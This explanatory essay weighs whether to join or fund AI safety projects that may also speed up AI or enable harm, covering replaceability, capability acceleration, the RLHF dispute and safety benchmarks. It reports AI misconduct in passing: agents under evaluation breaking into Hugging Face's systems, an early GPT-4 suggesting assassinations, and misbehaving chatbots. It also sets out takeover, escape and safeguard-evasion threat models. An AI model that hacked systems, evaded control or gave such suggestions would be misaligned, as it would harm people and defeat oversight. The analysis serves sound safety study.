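# Deciding whether to work on AI safety projects that may also do harm

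## What makes a safety project morally ambiguous

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Companies, governments, universities and charities all fund it. Some of the projects they fund are morally ambiguous, meaning that they may lower the chance of a catastrophe from AI but also carry a real chance of raising it. People have long disagreed about how to decide whether to join, fund or start such projects, and three cases help show why the decision is hard.

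Suppose a research team invents a training method that makes AI models follow instructions more faithfully. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. A model that does what people ask is less likely to do something nobody wanted. It is also a better product, so its maker earns more, raises more money and can train a stronger model sooner.

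When a team publishes a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, governments and companies use the scores to identify which models need stronger safeguards. But developers can use the same test to measure improvements in their next model, investors may take a high score as a sign of commercial promise, and criminals can use the scores to choose a model.

The last case is a scheme to track all large AI computing. Data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide, and War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of nuclear arms control, describes a pact in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size. Each side would get warning of what the other was building. The main risk it identifies is that every gain in assurance may also expose strategic secrets, as on-site inspections threatened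 to do in the test-ban talks of 1963. A system that could stop a reckless training run could also let one government decide who may train a model at all. American lawmakers and officials are already assembling parts of such a system for reasons of national security. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026, a bill that would require location tracking for exported AI chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule in force since November 19 that requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a certain amount of computing to companies headquartered in China.

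### The terms, and the systems at issue

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, while alignment is the work of making it try to do what its designers or users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by about 100 experts, defines alignment as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A model that is perfectly aligned with a criminal user can therefore harm other people.

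Capability acceleration means that a piece of work makes more powerful AI arrive sooner. A single project usually shifts the date only slightly, so it makes sense to measure the shift in days or weeks. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. Concentration of power means that a person or small group gains control that others can no longer check. A company that grows very rich has concentrated power in this sense only if courts, voters and rivals can no longer restrain it.

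"Catastrophe" here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their own future. Most people who argue about ambiguous projects use the word in this sense. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a much lower threshold. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

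The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of their time, and increasingly agents, which use such models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, treats the breach as evidence about loss of control. The panel uses that term to mean that people can no longer count on steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts on its own. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but says that stopping this one incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

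Misuse has also become a more serious concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that models now beat PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. It puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard that only the leading companies apply can therefore delay misuse only for a limited time.

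*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) names three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. A morally ambiguous project can worsen any of them. It raises the risk of losing control mainly by speeding up AI development, which leaves less time to learn how to align and contain stronger systems. Concentration of power is probably the easiest threat to overlook. In Transformer's February 2026 interview, *Yoshua Bengio*, the computer scientist complained that questions of monopoly and political control get less attention than they deserve.

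### Is any kind of research safe to advance?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that whether any research field does good depends on who uses its results, and that technical AI safety and alignment are no exception. If he is right, a researcher can't avoid these problems by choosing a different field.

Critch gives three examples of properties that safety researchers value. An obedient model will help build unsafe AI if its user asks, and programmers already use coding assistants for such work. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. A truthful model gives true answers to someone trying to make a dangerous model. In each case, the effect of the same technical result depends on who receives it.

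Critch argues against the common practice of sorting research into "safety" and "capabilities" and assuming that the first protects people while the second brings powerful AI closer. Alignment advances, Critch argues, almost always bring powerful AI closer too, because companies immediately use them in products and in tools for their own engineers. Some safety advances leave people less safe. Faster progress is also sometimes safer, because if computing power accumulates for years while methods stand still, a late breakthrough could use all of it at once. Researchers therefore have a duty to form a "social model", an explicit picture of which companies, governments and individuals will pick up the work and what they will do with it. Critch acknowledges having no method to offer for forming one.

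In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, another AI researcher, argues that nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes valuable while remaining untrustworthy. Its owner then has a strong incentive to release it, because the owner collects the profit while everybody shares the risk. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". If he is right, partial success in alignment could raise the total risk for a while, even though each system is better behaved than the one before.

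Critch's point that people could misuse any advance does not show how often they will, and work with some bad uses can still do good on average. But Critch is right that the label on a piece of research is weak evidence about its effect, and nobody can estimate the average effect without some view of who will use the research.

The strongest reply is that some work helps under almost any social conditions, so a rough idea of who will use it is enough. For example, someone who believes that runaway AI is both more likely and worse than anything people would do with AI they control can support research on control without asking who will apply it. That conclusion follows only from this ranking of dangers, so someone who fears a dictator with obedient AI about as much as runaway AI has no reason to accept it.

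Another version is to look for work that all parties want. Casper and Mindermann argue that companies and countries competing on capabilities often have a common interest in research on managing risks, and that sharing much of this research benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage. Their priorities include screening of commercial DNA orders, faster repair of flaws in critical software, and common reporting of serious incidents. It is hard to think of a government or company that would make the world much more dangerous by having a DNA-screening standard.

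This version seems right for such measures, but it applies to fewer projects than its supporters might like. The safest items on the list are defences outside the model, such as DNA screening, which don't contradict Critch's claim because it was about technical advances in AI. A measure can also be risky even if it barely affects a company's competitiveness. If every company adopts a training method, their rivalry is unchanged, but the method may still bring powerful AI closer for all of them. The benefit, if not the harm, also still depends on social conditions. Casper and Mindermann themselves say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had used them. Projects seem to differ greatly in how much we need a social model to judge them, from very little for DNA screening to a lot for work on obedience.

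### What eleven experts advised

Before Critch wrote, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours had asked people in the field a narrower question: should someone who wants to reduce AI risk take a role that advances capabilities? It wrote to the 22 people it thought best informed, who it knew held a range of views, and its *Anonymous advice* prints the 11 answers it received. The answers date from 2022 or early 2023, since one cites the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and another refers to GPT-4, released in March 2023, as a future model.

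Three of the respondents firmly oppose speeding up capabilities. One of them writes that no plan exists for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) from destroying the world, and that publishing advances in these circumstances is unacceptable under any moral theory. A fourth advises scepticism by default, with exceptions for a large benefit elsewhere. Three others think such roles are often worth taking, under certain conditions. The remaining four say, in different ways, that it depends on the work.

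Much of the disagreement is about how much one person adds. A respondent on the favourable side argues that one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, while a safety-minded person inside the field may shape its norms and bring back skills. The same respondent does not apply this argument to large laboratories and funders. One opponent replies, in effect, that a headcount is the wrong measure because a few top researchers and engineers account for a large part of all progress. Both could be right, because how much a person adds may depend on who they are.

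People also disagree about how much delaying AGI would help. One opponent of acceleration gives an example with invented figures, in which humanity survives for five years after the first AGI, and some part of the alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study or 10 years with one. Five years with AGI would then be enough to solve half of that part, and the other half would need ten years of work beforehand. Acceleration would leave less time for that work. Others doubt that delay is clearly good. If AGI arrived earlier, fewer groups might be building it at the critical moment. Some alignment research also needs capable models to work on, and heavy spending now might make later growth in AI capabilities less abrupt.

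Several answers focus on secrecy, which is a version of Critch's point. The most detailed comes from a respondent who thinks that publishing work on the main obstacles to AGI, such as the efficiency of training large models, is "probably net harmful, but not obviously so". This respondent advises avoiding such work unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful limits on disclosure, and worrying much less about student projects and most academic research. Another respondent thinks what matters is whether the major laboratories can deal with each other in good faith, and that a capabilities job is worth taking if the person in it can lower by about 1% one laboratory's estimate of the chance that another will betray it. It is hard to see how anyone would measure that. Two respondents also warn that people who take capabilities jobs tend to gradually come to think the risk is small.

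The eleven answers came from a list chosen for its variety, so they show the range of informed opinion but not how many people held each view. The half who did not reply may also have differed from the half who did. A larger survey suggests that typical views on a related question are more moderate. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a technology company. The researchers generally disagreed that nobody should do alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities, but wrongly expected their colleagues to agree. More than 60% of them also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio suggests they think capabilities research is moving too fast for alignment work to add much to it, though on this point the respondents only rated statements and gave no reasons.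 They had volunteered through two online forums, and the question was about alignment research with side effects, which is a milder case than a job in capabilities.

Events since then have supported both sides. AI companies have grown so much that one more employee is a smaller share of their staff than in 2022, and the AI agents of 2026 have strengthened the case for wanting more time.

Because informed people disagree so much on the general question, the decision has to rest on the particular project. The person deciding first describes the work plainly, along with the counterfactual, meaning what would happen if they did not do it. They then estimate three harms: how much sooner more powerful AI would arrive, how much the work would help people misuse AI, and who would gain power from it. They weigh these harms against the expected benefit, though they often can't tell whether the net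 effect is good or bad. Even if it is good, the work may still be wrong, because some ways of doing harm may be wrong even when they prevent a greater harm. Finally, they check their judgment for bias and against the views of others, and decide in advance what would make them stop. Deciding whether to take a job at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models of its time, requires all of these steps.

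## Describing the project and what would happen without it

The first step is to write down what the project will actually produce, whatever its label. The outputs usually include papers, code, data, trained people, reputation and money. For each one, the person deciding notes who will receive it, what they could do with it, and what would have to be true for the hoped-for benefit to follow. For a team that builds a test of whether AI models can break into computer networks, the notes might look like this:

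| Output | Who receives it | What they could do with it | What must be true for the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Everyone, including AI developers | Learn which skills current models lack | Companies or officials act on the scores |
| Code | Developers, universities, criminals | Measure and improve a model's hacking | Developers run the test before release |
| Data (tasks and answers) | The team's funders and partners | Train a model on the answers | The answers stay private |
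| Trained people | Their next employers | Put them to work on capabilities | Enough of them stay in safety work |
| Reputation | Companies whose models the team tests | Advertise that an outsider tested the model | The team is free to publish bad results |
| Money | Staff, and companies that sell computing and model access | Pay for further AI development | The spending buys more safety than it costs |

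The last column is easy to leave vague. Suppose the team estimates an 80% chance that developers will run the test before release, a 70% chance that the score will then be accurate, and a 50% chance that a bad score will change anyone's plans. The chance of all three is only 28%. The harm may need fewer steps, since a developer only has to use the test to improve its next model, which it wants to do anyway.

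A project's work may go to recipients that outsiders don't expect. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test AI models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Many of the contributors did not know about these terms. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch employee called this a mistake and wished that Epoch had negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Neither source shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a mathematician who thought the benchmark was neutral was wrong about who would hold it,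 and could have found out only by asking who was paying, who would own the problems and who would see the solutions.

Of all its outputs, a project has the least control over the people it trains, because they choose their own next jobs. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports on a survey of former participants in MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. Three of those who had finished by early 2024 said they now worked on AI capabilities. That is a small number, but anyone funding such a programme should expect some participants to go on to capabilities work.

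### How safety work can backfire

Two published checklists help find harms that the first draft of the map missed. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four ways alignment work can increase large-scale risks.

They call the first the relative progress problem, in which a project advances capabilities more than safeguards. The project may improve products and engineers' tools, as Critch described. Capabilities researchers may relabel their work to get safety money, and talk of danger may convince people that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for. The project may also produce stray insights that help people design stronger models. For example, Michael Poli and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they could not have developed their method for handling longer texts without inspiration from interpretability research. Guest and colleagues doubt that such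 accidents matter much, since so many people are already trying to build more capable systems on purpose.

Alignment work can also create a false sense of security by making a system, or AI in general, look safer than it is. In 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that visibly misbehaved. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft had not fixed it first. The chatbot's behavior alerted many people to a problem that a fix would have hidden, without causing much harm, and the fixes available might not have worked on stronger models.

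The "dangerous valley" problem is the same as Krueger's ditch of danger, in which a system becomes safe enough to sell before it is safe enough for everyone else. For example, suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and benefit its customers by another $20 billion, while a disaster would cost the developer $100 billion and the world $10 trillion. The developer gains from a release if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but the world gains only if it is below 0.3%. A project that lowers the chance from 50% to 1% therefore leads to a release that the world would be better off without. A project that lowers it from 5% to 1% is an improvement, because the developer would have released the system at 5% anyway.

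*Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on backfire risks, includes a related argument by the computer scientist Wei Dai. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system with safety problems they can easily see. Solving those problems removes their reason to wait and leaves less time to work on the problems they can't see. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value. That seems right only if the visible problem would have delayed the release, which depends on the company.

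The last item from Guest and colleagues is the bad principal problem. The "principal" is the person or organisation that a system is aligned with, and if the principal wants to do harm, better alignment helps it do so. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses obedient AI for mass surveillance. The problem does not arise when only a customer wants to do harm, because a model aligned with a well-meaning developer will tend to refuse. But a model trained only to please its users may comply. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, it trained an early version to be as helpful as possible. A tester who posed as an opponent of AI got that version to suggest assassinating leaders of the field, whom it named.

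The second checklist, from *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), covers governance and activism as well as technical work. All the examples in the table below are invented except the last.

| Item on the list | How it could do harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable policy | Regulation may be bad, raise the risk of war between great powers, or give too much or too little power to the centre | A licensing law keeps strong models from criminals but leaves them with a few companies |
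| Polarisation | Activism may turn people against the cause | One party adopts a campaign's demands, so the other party rejects them |
| Human takeover | Keeping AI under control may help a person seize power, which could be worse than AI seizing it | Army officers use fully obedient AI in a coup |
| Hostile AI | Attempts to control AI may turn it against people | A company keeps deceiving its models in tests, and later models learn to distrust it |
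| AI whose welfare matters | Controlling such AI may be cruel, and preventing human extinction may matter less if AI lives would also have value | A laboratory confines systems that can suffer |
| False reassurance | Weak or misleading work may make a company look safe | A company advertises its safety team and ignores the team's findings |
| Falling standards | As the field grows and turns professional, its members may become less honest | A charity plays down a bad result to keep a donor |
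| Faster capabilities | Research, recruitment, funding and publicity may bring powerful AI closer | AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |

Even this list is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out in an interview excerpted in *Quotes* that an exciting method may draw people away from one that would have worked. Jamie Harris, commenting on Schmied's list, added that safety work might delay the benefits of AI, or prevent them altogether, if the dangers turn out to be small. Schmied replied that delay is unimportant from a longtermist perspective, which judges actions mainly by their effects on the long-run future. But AI-designed medicines might save some people alive today, so someone who gives those people more weight has good reason to keep delay on the list.

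Neither checklist includes probabilities, and with enough imagination almost any project can be connected to most of the items. Schmied does not think the field has done more harm than good, and puts the chance that it has been net positive at "maybe 60%", but holds that view very loosely. Guest and colleagues are more confident, and expect that people can avoid or reduce the four listed problems well enough to make alignment work highly beneficial. A sensible rule is to pursue an item only if the map includes a recipient who could cause it. Under this rule, a team testing hacking skills would rank false reassurance and faster capabilities near the top, and hostile AI near the bottom.

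### Four questions about the counterfactual

The map describes a world in which the project goes ahead. The project's effect is the difference between that world and the counterfactual, in which this person does not do the work. Describing the counterfactual requires answering four questions, and people often answer only one of them, by saying that someone else would do the work anyway.

The first question is whether anyone else would do the work at all. The answers in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* vary among organisations that came out of the same programme, and they are guesses by people with a reason to be grateful to it. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The response about Timaeus, another research organisation, was that something like its agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had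 probably brought it forward by more than a year.

As the Timaeus answer suggests, one should also ask how much later the work would happen without the project. The delay may differ between the project's helpful and harmful parts. AI systems increasingly do AI research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that they may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. If so, others might produce the project's capabilities results within weeks but take much longer to produce its safety results. That would favour safety projects with modest side effects on capabilities, but nobody has yet shown that the gap is large.

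A project's effect also depends on how differently others would have done the work. Another group might have built FrontierMath on terms that kept every answer from the companies or gave one company everything. Guest and colleagues make a similar point about funding alignment. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems more useful, so public money for alignment work that does this may replace money the companies would have spent. They recommend that governments and foundations favour work that reduces large-scale risks without adding much to a product's usefulness, because companies are more likely to neglect it.

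Finally, the decision depends on what the person would do instead. If a biologist could either join a project on obedient AI or help set up DNA screening, the project has to be better than the screening, not just better than doing nothing. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early article on harmful industries, treats it as obvious that someone should prefer another job that does about as much good and no harm.

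### Replaceability

The best-known version of this reasoning concerns jobs. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a doctor, Sophie, who would save ten lives a week working for a charity. The post is competitive, so if Sophie turned it down, the charity would hire someone slightly less good, who would save nine. Taking the job therefore saves one more life a week, not ten. MacAskill uses nine out of ten only as an illustration, and elsewhere assumes that half of the benefit would happen anyway. A donor is harder to replace, since most people in well-paid jobs give little away.

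MacAskill then applies the argument to harm. If Sophie turned down a job at a petrochemical company, another engineer would take it and the company would probably emit just as much carbon dioxide. Sophie might even keep emissions lower than the other engineer would, because she cares about the climate.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI job. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of harm in a job, and Tom, the next candidate, would do 8. Ana's direct marginal harm, the harm her choice adds in that job, is 10 − 8 = 2. This leaves out what Tom does next. If he joins a rival company and does 5 units of harm that nobody would otherwise have done, Ana's choice adds 7 units in total. If he instead finds work that prevents 3 units of harm, her choice reduces total harm by 1 unit.

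In reality the chain is longer, because Tom's new job might have gone to a third person, who then goes elsewhere. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this the Iteration Effect and criticises comparing just two candidates as a "Simple Analysis". MacAskill also concedes that replacement can be much more complicated than in the doctor example.

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, later decided that the charity had oversimplified the argument. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using that as a partial defence of harmful jobs. One reason is that employers select for skill. The top candidate is often much better than the next, and in a harmful job better work can mean more harm. If Tom were so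 much less able than Ana that he would do only 3 units, Ana would add 7. The charity's earlier article had argued the opposite about banking, on the grounds that so many strong people apply that the choice among the best is nearly random. Hiring in frontier AI research is probably less random, at least if a few top researchers account for much of the progress, as one expert who advised 80,000 Hours believed.

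Talent may also be so scarce that nobody takes the job. If there is a 40% chance that the post stays empty without Ana, the expected harm without her falls from 8 units to 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and she adds 5.2 units. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* quotes a technology executive who says that AI safety researchers are among the specialists large companies recruit most aggressively, and that posts which once took two or three months to fill now take four to six months or more. This is one executive's impression, and slow searches can still succeed, but it suggests that replacement takes time.

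Some employers have no fixed number of posts at all. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hires everyone who meets its standard. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place. More generally, the textbook model of supply and demand that Kuhn uses implies that one extra applicant raises total employment by

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

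jobs, where e_d measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages and e_s how strongly the supply of workers does. If the two are equal, the extra applicant adds half a job. If employers will hire any number of qualified people at the going wage, e_d is infinite and the applicant adds a whole one. In a comment on the article, Todd put the realistic range at 0.2 to 0.8. If all workers were alike, Ana's 10 units of harm would then become something between 2 and 8, which is less than 10 but hardly negligible.

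Kuhn's last objection is that outsiders can't see how firms make hiring decisions, which makes replaceability nearly impossible to assess in general. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that this is no reason to assume a new worker displaces no one. Even a firm with a set hiring standard probably raises it when its industry gets crowded, so the supply-and-demand estimate is still the best default. Christiano seems right about the default, but 80,000 Hours suggests an easy improvement, which is to ask the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

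None of these figures shows whether it matters morally who does the harm, or whether a worker also strengthens the institution's work outside their own job.

### Common mistakes in the comparison

People often judge a project as if no one else would do similar work without it. The founder of a testing company may credit the company with every dangerous model it catches, even if a government institute would have built a similar test a year later. Critics make the same mistake when they blame the company for the use of its test by developers who would otherwise have written their own.

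Another mistake is to judge a project by the average of its field. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* warns against this in the case of finance, which employs about 6 million people in the United States in work that ranges from legal compliance to trading. All of those jobs are highly unlikely to be harmful. Similarly, interpretability research may do little for capabilities on average, but that is no reason to think the same of a project whose main result is a more efficient design for large models. The average also usually overstates what a newcomer adds, since the thousandth person in a field tends to add less than the tenth.

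People are especially tempted to count a benefit as their own and a harm as inevitable. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a critique of MacAskill's argument, describes how a banker who gives to charity could do this. The banker can easily count the lives the donations save but can hardly estimate the damage the bank does. The banker also feels wholly responsible for the good, but feels that everyone else shares the blame for the harm.

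Suppose Ana's job would also do good, 12 units if she takes it and 9 if Tom does. The net difference she makes is (12 − 9) − (10 − 8) = 1 unit of good. If she counts all 12 units of good but only the 2 units of harm that Tom would not have done, she gets 10. A hostile critic who counts only the 3 extra units of good but all 10 units of harm gets −7.

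## Estimating how far the work speeds up AI

The next step is to estimate how much sooner more powerful AI would arrive because of the project. Nobody can measure this directly, but a rough formula helps:

days gained = speed-up × number of days it lasts

The speed-up is the fraction by which the project raises the pace of AI progress. For example, a training method that raises the pace by 0.1% for three years makes later systems arrive about a day earlier (0.001 × 1,095 days). If another group would have published the same method after one year, only the first year counts, and later systems arrive only about nine hours earlier.

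Safety work can speed up AI in at least five ways. It can yield a better training method, which capabilities researchers then use. It can make products more useful, so that customers and investors pay for more chips and staff. Other researchers can use its ideas to build stronger models, and people who gained their skills on the project can leave for capabilities jobs. The work can also fix a fault that was keeping a company from releasing a system.

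Some of these routes probably speed up AI much more than others. Paul Christiano has argued that safety researchers' ideas are mostly irrelevant to capabilities, because the field already gives too much weight to clever ideas and too little to spending more on larger models. In his view, safety-minded people have sped up AI mainly by deliberately helping to correct that mistake, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020, and not as a by-product of safety research. There are exceptions, such as the method for longer texts that drew on interpretability research. But if Christiano is right, someone judging a project should worry more about the staff and money it sends to large training runs than about the ideas in its papers.

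### Problems that developers can and cannot see

The effect of removing an obstacle to release is especially hard to quantify, because it depends on what company leaders notice. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if leaders and officials can easily understand it, and illegible if they are likely to overlook it. A chatbot that insults customers is a legible problem. Dai's list *Problems I've tried to legibilize* contains less obvious ones, such as AI systems' weakness at philosophy, which could mislead people who rely on AI to do safety research.

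Wei Dai's warning that fixing visible faults can hasten a release applies only to legible problems, the ones leaders understand. Making an illegible problem legible gives leaders a new reason to wait, so Wei Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem. A project can also turn from helpful to harmful partway through if leaders come to understand the problem it addresses while other problems remain unnoticed.

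One commenter doubts the premise that leaders will wait, which the commenter calls "the halt assumption." For example, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the scandal in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The commenter also suspects that people neglect many illegible problems for good reason.

Whether leaders would delay a release to fix a fault depends on the company, so the estimate has to be about a particular one. Suppose a fault has a 20% chance of delaying a release by 30 days, and the project would remove that fault. The project would then bring the release forward by an expected 0.2 × 30 = 6 days. It would speed up AI as a whole by less if rivals would have released similar systems in the meantime.

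### The dispute over human feedback

An argument from early 2023 about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how people make such estimates. In RLHF, developers usually train one model on people's ratings to predict which answers they prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the first model scores highly.

Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017 and left the company at the start of 2021. He saw it as a first step toward more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. These proposals use many of the same parts and were hard to work on before the basic version existed. After OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, he defended this work against the charge that it had mainly sped up AI.

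He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The formula above gives a similar answer, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He thought the effect was small partly because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and partly because companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.

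A critic who replied to Christiano online estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano found the $10 billion unreasonable. The critic defended it by estimating that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, counting what large companies spend internally, that this total varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of the variation depends on which products succeed. Successful products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT, the most successful of them, would need to account for only 8% to 20% of that to have added $10 billion.

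Christiano accepted the figure on this broad definition of investment. Ten billion dollars is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion. He guessed that raising total investment by 2% to 5% would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole would bring it forward by one to four weeks.

The critic replied that this money should count three to five times as much as most AI spending because it would go more directly into building AGI. Multiplying 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The critic's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because the critic also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. If RLHF accounts for half of that, its share is 4 to 8 weeks.

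All of these figures are guesses from 2023, and the inputs are very uncertain. Another commenter thought that the major companies would invest only about $50 billion in total that year. Investment has grown since then. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. An extra $10 billion is now a much smaller share of the total and would presumably speed up AI less.

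It is also easy to attribute too large an effect to too many causes. Christiano complained that applying the critic's reasoning to GPT-3, better chips and every big decision at Google would give effects that add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later corrected himself, because when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up to the square of the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each have an effect of $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

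The two estimates for ChatGPT were fairly close, since one range ended at four weeks and the other began at eight. They disagreed much more about RLHF. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only by imitation would have been about as successful, because people liked ChatGPT's free and simple interface and had not realised how good language models had become. A fair way to test this would be to train two copies of one model on the same budget, one with RLHF and one by imitation, and let the public use both.

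Their evidence was weaker. Christiano thought comparisons of two OpenAI models, only the later of which used RLHF, suggested a real but modest improvement, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic thought it could never succeed commercially. Christiano replied that the problem was poor training rather than the lack of RLHF, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Bing did. Companies worry a great deal about rare, embarrassing answers, which average test scores hardly reflect, so Bing may be the more relevant case, though a messy one.

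The rest of the dispute is about where the extra money went and when other companies would have adopted RLHF without OpenAI's example. On the second point, the critic observed that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system, and that it employed many of the same people.

Christiano seems right that much of the effect came from the decision to release a free chatbot. He says Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting attention. But a researcher who gives a method to a company usually has some idea whether the company will turn it into a product. The effect of a release, multiplied by its probability, therefore belongs in the estimate.

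### Should safety researchers avoid all side effects?

Someone who distrusts such estimates might prefer a simple rule. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues advise researchers to avoid "capabilities externalities" as far as possible. These are improvements in general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and efficient learning, that occur as a side effect of safety research. They don't count making a product more valuable as an externality in itself, although they accept that companies are more likely to deploy a system that seems safe.

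To follow the rule, researchers have to measure both safety and capabilities. For example, image models with higher general accuracy also tend to be better at noticing unusual inputs, so a team can improve this safety skill just by building a better model. The rule asks for a method that does better than the general trend. It also encourages researchers to break up vague goals. In Hendrycks and colleagues' analysis, truthfulness combines accuracy, which is a capability, with honesty and calibration, which are safety goals. (A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right.)

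Christiano objected that the rule gives up too much safety for too little delay. He would rather have 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of capabilities progress than 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities, where each unit takes about the same labour. If a unit of capabilities does as much harm as X units of safety do good, the first option is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the rule picks the better option only if X is greater than 9. He also guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought the rule's boundary was in the wrong place, because unreliable and false answers are a major obstacle to selling AI, so work on robustness and honesty speeds up AI too.

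A defender of the rule agreed that the ratio of safety to capabilities is what ultimately matters, but argued that researchers will make better decisions if they aim for almost no side effects than if they aim for that ratio directly. The defender's reason was that researchers face commercial pressure and can easily persuade themselves that their side effects are worth it.

Christiano has the better argument about what to value, but his opponent has a fair point about how people behave. Both might be satisfied by a narrower rule that safety researchers should not build larger models sooner just to study their problems. Christiano was more sympathetic to this view. Building such models early has a large side effect, and researchers can usually wait until others have built them. For most other work, the answer depends on X, which in turn depends on how much risk a week of acceleration adds.

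### Do safety tests measure safety?

Both approaches require researchers to tell safety progress from capabilities progress. In *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how well common safety benchmarks do this. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general skills, such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and combined them into one capabilities score per model. They weighted the tests so that this score varied as much as possible between models (the first principal component), and it captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

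An agreement of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capabilities tests agreed with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that agrees with them that closely measures little that they don't. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capabilities |
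|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Whether people can supervise AI on long texts | 88.8% |
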